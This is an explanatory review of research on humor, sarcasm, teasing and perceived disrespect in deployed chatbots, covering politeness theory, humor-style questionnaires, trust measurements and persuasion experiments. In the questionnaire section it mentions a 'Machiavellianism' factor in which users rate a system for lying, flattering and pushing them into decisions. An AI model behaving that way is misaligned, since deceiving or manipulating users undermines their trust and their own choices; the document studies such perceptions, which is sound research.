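# Humor, sarcasm and perceived disrespect in deployed conversational AI

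## How people come to hear a tone in a machine

A conversational AI system, or assistant, is a deployed program that talks with people in text or speech. Most assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Amazon's Alexa+, now run on a large language model, which learns how to continue a conversation from an enormous amount of writing. People use them for recipes, code, homework and company, and every reply has a style as well as content.

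Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg. A plain reply would be "Ten minutes for a firm yolk." A playful one might add "Eleven if the egg has been rude to you." A sarcastic one might add "Truly one of the great questions of our age." The cooking advice is the same each time. The playful line makes fun only of the egg, while the sarcastic line praises the question to imply that it was silly. Sarcasm is irony with a critical edge, in which the speaker means something other than what the words say. Some people would laugh at the sarcastic reply, and others would feel that the chatbot had called them stupid.

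People are bothered by perceived disrespect, the listener's judgment that a remark treats them as mattering less than they should, whatever anyone intended. When two people quarrel over such a remark, they usually argue about the intention ("I was only joking"). With an assistant, it is hard to say whose intention that would be, or whether there was one. People still react, and experimenters can measure their reactions.

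### Where the tone comes from

An assistant's tone starts with its training. A developer trains the model on text and then adjusts it towards the kind of reply the company wants. This gives the assistant a default tone, which it uses when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for another. That default can be very earnest. In *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026), German-speaking participants chatted with a film-recommending bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants whose bot had no personality instructions saw about as little humor in it as those whose bot was instructed to be serious.

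A model's manner also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. Changing these instructions is an easy way to change the manner because it requires no retraining. Dregger and colleagues produced mocking, friendly and self-mocking versions of the same GPT-4o bot just by describing the humor they wanted. They had less control over how often the bot joked. Once the prompt asked for humor, the model put a joke in almost every reply, and it was poor at recognizing when a joke was out of place.

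Users can also change an assistant's manner by choosing a personality setting, such as ChatGPT's Cynical or Alexa+'s Sassy. Their own wording shapes the tone too, even if they never choose a setting. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes experiments by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT gave shorter and less positive answers to impolite prompts. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) argues that models mirror the user's language, and that this creates a feeling of closeness and trust with no mental state behind it. A user who writes curtly may therefore get curt replies and attribute the coldness to the machine.

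The words on the screen look the same whichever layer of the system produced them, but the source matters for blame. Blame for a jibe is different when it comes from a mode the user switched on last week than when the system makes the same jibe by default.

### Why people react socially

The standard explanation goes back to Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, who worked at Stanford in the 1990s. They took known findings about how people treat each other and reran the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. The best-known case concerns politeness. Most people judge a lesson more kindly when the teacher asks about it than when a stranger does. Nass's group had students take a lesson from a desktop computer, which presented 20 facts about American culture, gave a test, and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students rated the lesson on that same computer and others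 on an identical one in another room. The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I", but students who used the same computer for the rating still scored it higher, at 5.6 against 4.5 on an index out of ten.

The group named the pattern "computers are social actors" (CASA). Very slight cues seemed to be enough to produce it. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, used a minimal set of cues to give computers dominant or submissive personalities, and reported that their 48 participants responded to them as they would to people with similar personalities. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of on-screen helpers, lists more results from this line of work. Users preferred computers that flattered them. They also preferred computers that criticized themselves to computers that criticized other computers, an early result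 loosely related to the finding that people respond better to jokes at the teller's own expense than to jokes at someone else's.

Reeves and Nass held that these reactions were automatic because human brains evolved in a world where only living things talked. On their account, experience with computers should make no difference. That claim now looks too strong. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reran the politeness experiment from the original scripts and found no difference, with scores of 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one. The original had ten people per group, while the replication had 132 people in two groups, enough to detect an effect much smaller than the one Nass reported.

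Heyselaar's explanation is that a computer that praised people was a novelty in the early 1990s but ordinary by 2022. The experiment did not test this, and Heyselaar also suggests a rival explanation, that people who assume all computers share their data may have been polite on both machines. A desktop that calls itself "this computer" is also a poor stand-in for a chatty assistant. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the CASA experiments typically used single sessions with fixed-rule machines, so they could not capture what happens with a chatbot that remembers its user.

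Klein (2025), *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, pooled 142 papers with nearly 42,000 participants. The experiments made text chatbots more or less human-like and recorded what people thought, felt and did. Human-like cues improved responses by 0.36 of a standard deviation, a small but fairly secure effect.

A harder test compares a machine with a person who behaves the same way. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, gathered 162 studies that did this. People liked the machine less than the matched human (by 0.35 of a standard deviation), thought it less competent (0.46), behaved less generously towards it (0.65) and saw its actions as less intentional (0.71). Trust in the partner, satisfaction and enjoyment did not differ significantly.

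The gap between how much people see humans and machines as acting on purpose matters for insults and sarcasm, because it is hard to feel insulted by something that cannot mean it. But the gap was large only face to face, presumably mostly with robots. When people dealt with their partner through a computer, it shrank and was no longer significant. Someone typing to an assistant may credit it with nearly as much purpose as they would a stranger in a chat window.

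Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, so most of the machines in their sample are older than the assistants people use now. They found little research on hostility, blame or distrust, and they warn that these reactions may not simply be the opposite of pleasant ones. Frequent users may also treat machines less like people. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a proposed revision of CASA in which people develop separate habits for dealing with machines and stop relying on the ones they use with each other. CASA is therefore a tendency that depends on the machine and on the user's history with it, and findings about rude colleagues cannot be assumed to hold for rude chatbots.

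### Warmth, competence and face

Psychologists who study first impressions find that people judge each other on two main dimensions. Warmth is how friendly or hostile someone's intentions seem, and competence is how able they seem to carry those intentions out. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) notes that warmth usually carries more weight in interactions between people.

Whether an assistant's warmth or competence matters more depends on what people are asked to judge. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, instructed a Gemini chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence in every combination, and had 58 people, mostly students, talk with it and rate it on seven-point scales. Going from minimal to maximal warmth made the bot seem 1.3 points more human-like, while competence made no significant difference.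 Competence raised trust by 2.3 points, and warmth raised it by 0.6. Nearly all the benefit of warmth came between minimal and medium.

Going by those numbers, a sarcastic but correct answer about eggs should reduce users' goodwill toward the assistant somewhat and their trust only a little. However, the experiment varied friendliness rather than sarcasm, and mockery, unlike mere coolness, is a comment on the user.

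Politeness theory supplies the missing piece. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word face for the public standing that a person claims in a conversation and that others can support or threaten. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987), split it into two wants. Positive face is the wish that others approve of you. Negative face is the wish that they leave you free to do as you like. A face-threatening act is one that by its nature runs against either wish: criticism and mockery threaten positive face, orders and requests threaten negative face. Brown and Levinson even wrote a sum for how serious the threat is:

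W = D + P + R

Here D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the act is in their culture. The bigger W is, the more a polite speaker will do to lessen the offense, by showing liking (positive politeness), by hedging and apologizing (negative politeness), by hinting, or by keeping quiet.

It is not obvious what values to use in the sum for an assistant. P is large because the user can close the window at any moment. D is large on the first day and perhaps smaller after a year of daily use, so a tease that would be rude at first might later become a running joke. *Talking Past the Machine* reports that models overuse negative politeness even where building rapport would fit better. Users still judge polite systems more trustworthy.

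Machines could offend people long before language models. Nass reported that callers reacted worse to a telephone system that blamed them when it misheard than to one that blamed noise on the line, even though the blame contained no joke and presumably no malice. He also reported that the blaming system worked less well.

### A scale for aggressive humor

Humor can support face or attack it. In 2003 the psychologist Rod Martin and his colleagues proposed four styles of humor, which most later work uses. Affiliative humor amuses other people and puts them at ease. Self-enhancing humor helps a person stay cheerful when things go wrong. Aggressive humor amuses by mocking someone. Self-defeating humor wins approval by belittling oneself. The line about the rude egg is affiliative, and the line about the great questions of our age is aggressive, at least if the user hears it as aimed at them.

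Dregger and colleagues applied this classification to machines. They started from the Artificial Personality Model, which Dregger had introduced in 2023 based on an expert study. It had seven dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, humor, honesty, artificiality and serviceability. The model did not yet subdivide humor, and no questionnaire existed to measure any of the dimensions. Dregger and colleagues divided humor into a general sense of humor and three of Martin's styles. They left out the self-enhancing style because it concerns a speaker's private mood, which they did not want to ascribe to a machine. They wrote 127 questionnaire items, cut them to 90 after four specialists reviewed them, and tested those in three experiments with a total of 395 people.

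The film bot was the experiment on humor. It had 172 participants in five groups, and each group rated its own version of the bot on every style:

| Version of the bot | Aggressive humor | Affiliative humor | Self-defeating humor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 4.00 | 2.87 | 2.64 |
| Affiliative | 2.29 | 3.04 | 2.85 |
| Self-defeating | 2.25 | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Serious | 1.91 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| No personality prompt | 1.88 | 2.09 | 2.35 |

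Participants easily recognized aggression but had trouble recognizing friendliness. The affiliative bot did not score significantly higher on affiliative humor than the aggressive bot, and the bot that made fun of itself scored highest.

On the four items of the final aggressive scale, respondents rate whether the system often uses sarcasm or irony, whether it makes jokes about the user, whether it plays with taboos, and whether users might find its humor offensive. Only the item about jokes on the user clearly has a target, so irony about the weather or a taboo joke about nobody present would also raise the score. For the item on offense, respondents guess how users in general might react, though it would be more useful to know whether they took offense themselves. The scale also combines teasing and sarcasm, which people can take very differently. Separate items under agreeableness cover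 respect and politeness. A high score on the aggressive scale therefore means that people heard a sharp tone, but not necessarily that they felt slighted.

The questionnaire's scale for aggressive humor had a respectable Cronbach's alpha in all three experiments (.88, .84 and .70). Alpha is the usual check on whether the items of a scale belong together, and it comes close to 1 when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. The structure of the whole questionnaire is less certain. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people answer alike, found six interpretable groups in the film experiment, no stable grouping in the next one (88 people), and seven groups in the last that didn't quite match the earlier six. The humor items formed a group in both experiments where a structure appeared. But 172 people is a small sample for 90 items, and nobody has yet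 confirmed the structure on fresh data. The participants were also well-educated German speakers who had only short chats.

Items about lying, flattering and pushing the user into decisions formed an unplanned group of their own, which Dregger and colleagues named Machiavellianism. Users evidently distinguish joking from manipulation, though scores for the two were somewhat correlated (.30 in the last experiment).

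### Trust, reliance and compliance

All of these scores come from people. Researchers have also tried giving the questionnaire to the model itself, which would be cheaper. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire from the ways language models differ, so that a bad result couldn't be blamed on vocabulary borrowed from humans. Human raters and AI judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved (an average correlation of .51), but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched the human ratings (.09). A model's description of itself as respectful is therefore almost no evidence that people will find it respectful.

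People's reports about themselves also need care, because what they feel about an assistant can differ from what they do with it. Trust is believing a source dependable, reliance is acting on its answers, and compliance is doing what it asks. Someone who boils eggs for the ten minutes an assistant recommends is relying on it, even if they think the answer is probably wrong. If they then give it a five-star rating because it asked for one, they are complying with a request, which is separate from relying on its cooking advice.

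*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 407 participants read about a fictional city where experts recommend a risk budget for a new flood barrier, then voted on the budget. Afterward they talked with an assistant that argued against the experts, always with the same arguments. The assistant used a neutral tone with some participants and a warm one, with greetings, praise and emojis, with others. Some participants also got explanations fitted to their job or hobbies. Yazan and colleagues counted a change in confidence as persuasion and a change of vote as reliance.

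The neutral assistant with no personal touches shifted confidence most. Warmth on its own made the assistant less persuasive. Yet the votes hardly noticed: in every group most of the people who had first approved the budget now rejected it, and tone made no detectable difference to how many. A study that had measured only confidence would have reported that warmth backfires, and one that had measured only votes would have reported that tone is irrelevant. (Everyone heard the experts first and the assistant last, so some of the switching may be due to the order and not to any special pull of AI.)

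Participants who trusted the assistant more also tended to rely on it more. But those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted the assistant's competence less, yet followed it more.

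## Humor: what a joke does to liking, trust and perceived competence

Users may like an assistant more when it jokes without being more willing to believe its advice. Most experiments on harmless machine humor have measured something close to liking, which rose modestly or not at all. Fewer have measured trust, and in the most detailed of these, trust dropped when the machine joked.

### What makes something funny

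McGraw and Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, proposed that people laugh when they see something as a violation and, at the same time, as harmless. A violation is anything that threatens their sense of how the world ought to be. It may be a moral offense, a breach of manners, a misuse of language or a mock attack such as tickling.

A violation can seem benign because another rule allows it. A pun, for example, breaks a convention of language but makes sense if one reads the word differently. A violation can also seem benign because the listener doesn't care much about the broken rule, or because the violation feels distant or hypothetical.

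In the playful answer about boiling an egg, "Eleven if the egg has been rude to you," the violation is the idea of boiling someone for an extra minute as punishment for bad manners. It is benign because an egg cannot be rude and will not suffer. A user who has both thoughts at once may smile.

A joke with no violation is dull. "Eleven if the egg is large" is just cooking advice. The original line would also become dull for a user who got it every morning, because within days it would no longer seem odd. The same words can offend if the violation isn't harmless. Suppose the user has just mentioned that they are learning to cook because their wife has died. The violation is now the assistant's levity about a bereavement. The user cares a great deal about that rule and the death is not remote, so nothing makes the joke seem benign. But a developer who removes every possible offense may remove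 the humor too.

McGraw and Warren tested the idea in five experiments, using much cruder material than an assistant would. In one, 73 people on a university campus read about a man whose late father had told him to do whatever he wished with the father's ashes. Some read that the son buried the ashes, and others that he snorted them. An observer who did not know which version each person had read recorded whether they smiled or laughed. Of those who read about the snorting, 32% did, compared with 8% of those who read about the burial. Participants then said whether they could see the act as wrong and whether they could see it as not wrong. Among those who could see it both ways, 44% had smiled or laughed, compared with 13% of the others.

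That fits the theory, but McGraw and Warren also hold that the three conditions are enough to produce humor, and more than half of the people who could see the act both ways showed no amusement. Perhaps some were amused without smiling. People can also see that an act could be excused without feeling that it is harmless. The theory is more useful for explaining why a joke failed than for predicting whether a joke will work.

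In another of the experiments, participants read about a church that raffled off a Hummer, a large and flashy car, to attract members. About two-thirds of churchgoers and non-churchgoers alike were disgusted, but 92% of non-churchgoers were amused, compared with 62% of churchgoers. Many people felt both amusement and disgust, so a user who laughs at an assistant's joke may still object to it, which a count of laughs would miss.

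People can also judge whether a joke is funny separately from whether it is appropriate when a machine tells it. In *Humor Style Drives Laughter, Topic Shapes Acceptability*, Velentza and Bosser (2026) had a humanoid robot tell eight jokes written by GPT-4 to 16 students in a French classroom. The students marked each joke as funny or not and as appropriate or not. They found jokes about French politics funny about as often as jokes about their classmates, but judged the political ones appropriate less often. The classmates had agreed beforehand that the stories behind the personal jokes could be joked about, which presumably helped to make those jokes benign. The evidence is limited, though, because the study had only 16 students, all from one class.

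### Does a joking machine become more likable?

Research on this question goes back to Clifford Nass's group. *Effects of Humor in Task-Oriented Human-Computer Interaction and Computer-Mediated Communication* (Morkes, 2000) describes four experiments on the common worry that jokes distract people from their work. In the first, participants did a task over a network with a partner they believed was a person in another room. In the second, participants believed their partner was a computer. The partner's comments were preprogrammed in both experiments, and only some participants received comments that included jokes.

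In the first experiment, people rated a joking partner as more likable, more cooperative and more similar to themselves. They also joked back more. The humor didn't change how long they spent on the task or how much effort they put in. Results were generally the same when people believed their partner was a computer, but they laughed less, were less sociable and felt less similar to their partner than people who believed it was human. Morkes concluded that Nass's theory needed revising.

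The other two experiments added jokes that people found unfunny. When the partner was supposedly human, these jokes left most ratings about the same as with no jokes, though people replied less sociably. Results were again broadly similar when the partner was supposedly a computer. Unfunny jokes seem to have brought little benefit but also done little harm, at least in a short session with nothing much at stake.

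Oliveira, Arriaga and colleagues (2021), in *Humor–robot interaction*, reviewed the research on robots. As Velentza and Bosser summarize it, humor generally improved people's view of the robot and of the interaction, but the results were inconsistent and many of the studies had weak methods. (Robots that provoke their users on purpose raise further questions, which belong with teasing.)

Li and Seaborn (2024), in *No Joke*, found that a joke had almost no effect on how well 249 Japanese adults aged 65 to 80 accepted an animated character. Each participant watched a video in which the character, Mikan, introduced itself. In one version Mikan laughed and joked that a computer was cold because somebody had left Windows open. In the second it only smiled, and in the third it kept a neutral face. Average acceptance was 2.9, 2.8 and 2.8 on a five-point scale.

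Li and Seaborn also looked for an effect on behavior. They asked participants to help train the character by writing a sample conversation, and 71% agreed after the laughing version, compared with 72% after both the smiling and neutral versions. The length of what they wrote did not differ significantly either. Acceptance did correlate with participants' general attitude to technology (.42) and to intelligent agents (.45).

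The result is evidence against the idea that a quick joke on first meeting will win over people who dislike technology, but it does not show that older people are indifferent to humor. All three versions contained a pun on the character's name, so the experiment compared some humor with slightly more. The extra humor was a single old computer joke in a video, and the questionnaires did not ask whether anyone found it funny.

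Afrouzi and Farivar (2025), in *Humanizing Chatbots*, suggest that humor could increase social presence, the feeling of dealing with a person, which might in turn lead customers to trust a chatbot more and tell it more about themselves. But their paper proposes an experiment and reports no results, so it offers no evidence yet that humor has these effects.

Dregger and colleagues built a film-recommending bot in friendly, mocking and serious versions, plus one with no personality instructions. The friendly version scored significantly higher than the mocking one on social presence, the sense that the bot is somebody (3.17 against 2.50). No other difference on that measure was significant, so friendly jokes did not make the bot feel clearly more like somebody than no jokes did. They did not make people more satisfied either. Average satisfaction was 3.51 with the friendly bot, 3.69 with the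 serious one and 3.68 with the one that had no personality instructions. The mocking bot did clearly worse, at 2.77. Enjoyment of the conversation did not differ significantly between the versions.

Recommending films is one of the safest settings for an assistant to joke in, so this result is discouraging for anyone who hopes friendly humor alone will improve a product. But the bot joked in almost every reply, and a bot that joked only once might have done better.

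### Does it matter that the comedian is a machine?

Morkes's participants laughed less when they thought their partner was a computer. That was in the 1990s, when people thought computers were bad at humor and were mostly right. To test whether the computer label still matters, an experimenter has to keep the jokes the same and change only who supposedly tells them.

*A funny companion* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) tested 57 native speakers of Mandarin. Participants read the setup of a joke, tried to guess the punch line, and then saw it. Some believed the jokes came from an AI chatbot, having chatted with a real one for three minutes beforehand, and others believed they came from a human. In fact, the same program showed everyone the same 90 puns, mixed with ordinary sentences that ended in the same phrases.

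On a five-point scale, people rated the puns 1.94 points funnier than the ordinary sentences when they credited them to AI, and 1.63 points funnier when they credited them to a human. The difference was not statistically significant, and if anything it favored AI. With fewer than 60 people in two groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Participants also wore caps that recorded the electrical activity of their brains, and the label did affect these recordings. About 400 milliseconds after a word that clashes with what came before, the brain usually produces a negative voltage known as the N400. The puns produced a smaller N400 when people credited them to AI (0.26 microvolts, against 1.31 for a human). A later positive wave, which researchers associate with emotion and evaluation, was larger for AI (2.68 against 0.27). Rao and colleagues suggest that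 people put less effort into working out the AI's puns, then reacted more strongly because they had not expected them to be good. The second part of this explanation is speculative. Surprise and novelty also enlarge the later wave, so it doesn't show that people enjoyed the AI's jokes more.

Earlier experiments by Bower and Steyvers, which Rao and colleagues describe, help explain why people still say machines aren't funny. When people had to guess who had written a joke, they tended to attribute the bad ones to AI. When they were told the source, they gave identical jokes similar ratings whether the jokes were labeled as human or AI. So people expected machines to be worse at jokes, but that expectation did not make a good joke seem less funny.

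Sympathy seems to depend more than humor does on who offers it. Rao and colleagues cite research in which people felt better understood by AI replies than by human ones until they learned who had written them, and then preferred the human replies. A plausible reason is that comfort depends on somebody caring, whereas a pun can work even if the teller has no experience of its subject.

An AI comedian can joke about being a machine if the audience already knows it is one. In *Not Human, Funnier*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 32 people, most in their twenties, watch two online stand-up routines by an openly artificial comedian. For one routine, the model had a generic instruction to host a talk show with jokes. For the other, it had detailed instructions based on stand-up videos and interviews with people from the comedy world, and it joked about being a machine. One of its lines was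 "My dream is just 404 not found", a reference to the error message for a missing web page.

People rated the machine-themed routine as funnier (4.89 against 3.72) and its comedian as warmer (4.36 against 3.41). They also rated the comedian slightly higher on competence, intelligence and likability, but none of those differences was significant. They rated the comedian lower on emotional stability.

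Viewers knew both times that the comedian wasn't human, so despite the paper's title, the study does not show that knowing this makes people laugh more. It also does not show that the machine theme helped, because the better routine also had instructions on irony, exaggeration, joke structure and pauses after punch lines, while the generic one rushed from joke to joke, which viewers complained about. Some viewers did say they liked hearing a machine talk about itself instead of pretending to shop for groceries. They were less fond of its repeated complaints about how humans treated it.

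### Trust, second by second

In the summer of 2024, researchers in Germany measured trust as jokes were being told. They wrote a nine-and-a-half-minute dialogue in which a person asks a talking machine about nutritional supplements. Most of the machine's answers were neutral and factual, and some named their sources. At intervals, the researchers added a humorous remark or an expression of empathy. They had tested the wording of these additions on 54 people.

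The participants watched a video of the dialogue rather than talking to the machine themselves, and imagined being the person who asked the questions. The video combined footage of a little-known IBM system with a slightly robotic female voice. As they watched, they moved a slider between 0 (not trustworthy at all) and 100 (very trustworthy). The slider started at 50, and the software recorded its position every second.

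In the laboratory, 36 people rated the machine 66 on average. The average fell to between 33 and 39 after each humorous remark, then quickly recovered. It fell less, to 51, after one of the four expressions of empathy, and the other three had no notable effect. Ratings were highest, up to about 81, when the machine named a source, drew a careful distinction or mentioned a risk of supplements.

The researchers then repeated the procedure online with 503 people selected to match the German population in gender, age and education. Average trust was almost the same, at 67, and the curve had a similar shape with smaller swings. Most of the drops after jokes appeared again. One exception was the last drop, after a joke at the machine's own expense. That joke had lowered trust in the laboratory but made no notable difference online.

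An average can hide people who don't mind the jokes at all. The researchers therefore used cluster analysis, a method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns, on all 574 slider readings from each online participant. They settled on four groups:

| Group | Share of participants | Trust after the jokes | Attitude to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwavering AI-Distrusters | 6.8% | About 16 after two jokes, and low throughout | The most negative, with the least experience of such systems |
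| Serious AI-Skeptics | 30.4% | Down to between 44 and 47 after every joke | Skeptical, but less dismissive |
| AI-Humanizing Rationalists | 44.3% | Down to about 61 or 62 after three jokes | More positive, and they saw the machine as very human-like |
| Empathic AI-Trustors | 18.5% | No notable drop | The most positive, with the most experience |

The two middle groups, which make up three-quarters of the sample, both trusted the machine less when it joked, but to different degrees. After a joke, the Serious AI-Skeptics' trust fell just below the neutral point of 50. The AI-Humanizing Rationalists stayed well above it, so joking did not destroy their trust. The Empathic AI-Trustors found the machine funnier than any other group did and continued to trust it.

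The boundaries between these four groups of users are partly the researchers' choice. Three groups fit best by one statistical criterion and four or five by another, and the researchers chose four because they could learn more from that division. The groups' differences in trust are expected, since the method sorted people by their trust ratings. The more informative result is that people who liked AI and used it often tended to give higher ratings. Liking AI could make the jokes more acceptable, or an easygoing attitude to machines could explain both the liking and the ratings.

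Interviews with 15 of the laboratory participants suggest why the ratings fell. Many thought the humor was fake, an imitation by something that could not know what was funny. One said the humor was supposed to make them trust the device more but had made them trust it less. Others found the jokes distracting or unprofessional, and compared the device to a doctor or scientist, who they would expect to stick to the facts. Few participants objected to humor altogether. Participants could imagine it making a dry subject more accessible, and some wanted to choose how the device talked.

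One interviewee moved the slider down because the joke did not fit, even though the information still seemed trustworthy. This is a problem for the experiment because the slider was partly recording annoyance. The researchers acknowledge that people may have mixed up trust with dislike. The slider also stayed where a participant last left it, so some readings reflect an opinion from several seconds earlier.

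Everyone watched the version with jokes, so nobody knows whether people would have trusted a humorless machine more by the end. The ratings dropped right after the jokes, so the jokes probably caused the drops, but the ratings also recovered. The experiment is good evidence that a joke can temporarily lower trust in factual advice, and much weaker evidence that it does lasting damage. It also had no human adviser for comparison. Research in the United States has found that humor can make human scientists seem more likable and more expert, so the German participants may have been reacting to a machine telling jokes or simply to jokes about supplements.

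### Can a bad joke make a machine look incompetent?

In eight experiments on humor among people, *Risky Business* (Bitterly, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2017) found that successful jokes raised the teller's status by making the teller seem confident and competent. Inappropriate jokes also signaled confidence, but they could still lower the teller's status. According to Mental Floss' *Jokes Can Make You Look More Competent at Work*, people who told inappropriate jokes seemed less competent, but those whose jokes were neutral or just badly told did not.

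These are the same two failures as in the egg joke, and the offensive one does more damage. Schweitzer explained the difference to the Harvard Gazette (2016) in terms of benign violations. A joke about 9/11 is too severe a violation, he said, while one about the War of 1812 is distant enough to seem harmless. Alex Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, adds that listeners think less of a teller who seems to believe the nasty sentiment in the joke, however good the timing.

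Only part of this is likely to carry over to machines. A junior employee's joke in a meeting signals confidence because the employee risks looking foolish in front of people who decide on promotions. An assistant takes no such risk, so there is less reason to read its jokes as a sign of confidence. It also has no rank in a group for a good joke to raise.

The penalty for bad judgment could carry over more easily. A user who sees an assistant joke at the wrong moment may reasonably wonder what else it has misunderstood. The German interviewees who called the humor unprofessional made a similar point. Fradera's point about endorsement also has a counterpart, because people can think worse of a model for repeating prejudices without believing that it hates anyone. In the study by Huang and colleagues, some people who watched the stand-up routines worried that jokes about social groups would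 reproduce prejudices from the internet text the model was trained on.

Still, this is an argument by analogy. The funnier routine in that study did not significantly increase perceived competence, and the unfunny jokes in Morkes's experiments did little harm. Neither study was designed to compare a dull joke with an offensive one from the same machine, as Bitterly and colleagues did with people. If perceived competence does fall, that will probably matter more than a loss of warmth, because competence had a much larger effect on trust when Kadambi and colleagues varied both in a chatbot.

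### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because the experimenters measured different things. Morkes found that people liked a joking partner, Huang and colleagues found that people saw a funnier one as warmer, and the German team found that people trusted a joking adviser less. The same assistant could have all three effects. Niculescu and colleagues reported in 2013 that humor could make a robot receptionist seem friendlier without necessarily making it more trustworthy. A company that only asks users whether they liked its assistant's jokes would not learn whether the jokes affected trust.

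The effect of a joke also depends on the stakes. People want accuracy more than humor from someone advising them on medication. Velentza and Bosser cite a finding that a joke can smooth over a robot's small failure but may increase frustration or distrust after a serious one. Jokes don't always help when the stakes are low, though, as friendly jokes did not raise satisfaction with the film bot.

The jokes varied widely between studies. Rao and colleagues tested puns in advance and discarded those people found unfunny, whereas Li and Seaborn used a single joke about Windows. The humor in the German video didn't help explain the material, and one interviewee thought a joke that illustrated the point might have helped. Timing may be as important as the choice of joke. Shin and colleagues (2023) and Xie and colleagues (2024) reported that humor at the right moment can increase a chatbot's perceived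 competence and people's trust in it, so humor doesn't always reduce trust. However, the film bot was poor at recognizing the right moment.

Culture probably explains some of the differences between these results, though it could be used to explain away any result that doesn't fit. McGraw argues in Medical Xpress' *People think immoral behavior is funny* (2010) that comedies are less successful abroad than dramas because cultures differ in what makes a violation benign. Germans tend to expect neutrality from anyone who explains science, which may have made the supplement jokes seem especially out of place. But none of these experiments tested the same jokes in two countries. The Japanese and German studies also differed in the participants' age, the kind of joke, the topic and the questions, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their results was due to culture.

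Finally, most of the evidence is what people said during or after a single short encounter. Li and Seaborn did count how many people would do a small favor for the character, but helping a machine shows compliance, not reliance. The German participants never had to decide whether to take a supplement, so someone who moved the slider down at every joke might still have bought the vitamin D.

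## Teasing: when a provocation is taken as friendly

Suppose somebody asks an assistant every Sunday how long to boil an egg, and one week it replies, "Ten minutes. I've had it engraved on a plaque for you." The remark makes fun of the user's memory, but the plaque is obviously made up, so the user can tell that the complaint isn't serious. This would be an ordinary tease between friends, but it may seem unfunny or hurtful coming from a machine.

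### A provocation with signals attached

*Just Teasing*, an influential 2001 review by the psychologist Dacher Keltner and his colleagues, defines a tease as a deliberate provocation accompanied by playful signals, which together comment on something relevant to the target. Removing the provocation from the plaque joke leaves just an egg timer, while removing the playful signals leaves the complaint "You ask me this every week".

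People signal playfulness by exaggerating, by putting on a voice, by smiling, and by laughing just before or after the remark. They also rely on shared history, since a friend who laughed at the same joke last month will probably recognize it today. Machines have some of these signals and lack others:

| Signal | Text assistant | Voice assistant | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | Yes, in the wording | Yes | Yes |
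| Voice | No | Yes, if the speech software can vary its tone to suit the joke | Same as a voice assistant |
| Face | Only emojis | Usually none | Some robots have movable faces, others fixed ones |
| Timing | Very little, since users read at their own pace | Pauses and laughter | Pauses, laughter and gestures |
| Shared history | Whatever the conversation or a memory feature preserves | The same | The same |

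A text assistant therefore depends heavily on exaggeration to show that it is teasing, but exaggeration also makes the insult worse for a user who misses the joke. "You have asked me this nine thousand times" is both more obviously a joke and a bigger complaint than "You have asked me this four times".

### The teaser's good intentions

People misread teases even when they can see and hear each other. Kruger, Gordon and Kuban (2006), in *Intentions in Teasing*, proposed two reasons. Teasers know they are joking and overestimate how obvious this is. They also see good intentions as a better excuse than their targets do. An earlier experiment by Kruger and Thomas Gilovich found a similar difference in how people weigh intentions. People who held a hand in icy water to earn money for charity judged their own altruism by how long they had meant to last, while observers judged it by how long they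 actually lasted.

Kruger and colleagues ran five studies of teasing. In the first, 35 pairs of college roommates each rated a single tease one had made about the other, using 11-point scales for qualities such as humor and meanness. On a combined index where higher means kinder, teasers gave the tease 7.77 and targets gave it 6.82. In the second, 35 couples rated four teases each. Targets again rated the teases as less kind than teasers did, but the gap was smaller, at roughly a quarter to half a point. No teaser rated their own intentions below the midpoint of the scale.

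The gap was widest in the third study, in which students recalled either teasing a friend or relative or being teased by one. Teasers averaged 8.49 and targets 6.53. Teasers and targets described different incidents, so targets may have remembered crueler ones. Kruger and colleagues doubt this, because in the couples study it made no difference which partner had chosen the tease. Teasers also rated their kidding as much more important than targets did (9.31 against 6.31).

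Targets' failure to see a teaser's good intentions may be only part of the trouble, because explaining those intentions seemed to help only a little. In the fourth study, 315 people described a tease they had made, and some also explained what they had meant. Another 315 people read these accounts. Readers without the explanation rated the teases 1.00 point lower than the teasers did, and readers with it rated them 0.73 lower. The explanation closed about a quarter of the gap, a result on the edge of statistical significance. An assistant that adds "just kidding" after a jibe probably can't expect a much larger effect.

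The fifth study most resembles teasing by a chatbot because the teasing was in writing, between strangers, and under instructions. Groups of three students spent about ten minutes answering questions such as what their favorite movies were. One student in each group then wrote a personality description that teased another. The experimenter privately told some writers to be playful, as they would with someone they liked, and others to take the person down a peg. All three students rated the description on scales from 0 to 5.

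When the writer meant to be playful, writer and target gave nearly the same rating (2.56 and 2.45). When the writer meant harm, the usual gap reversed, and writers judged their own words more harshly than the targets did (1.39 against 1.81). In both cases the writers seem to have read their intentions into the text. The ratings from the third student, who had no part in the tease, did not differ significantly from the target's.

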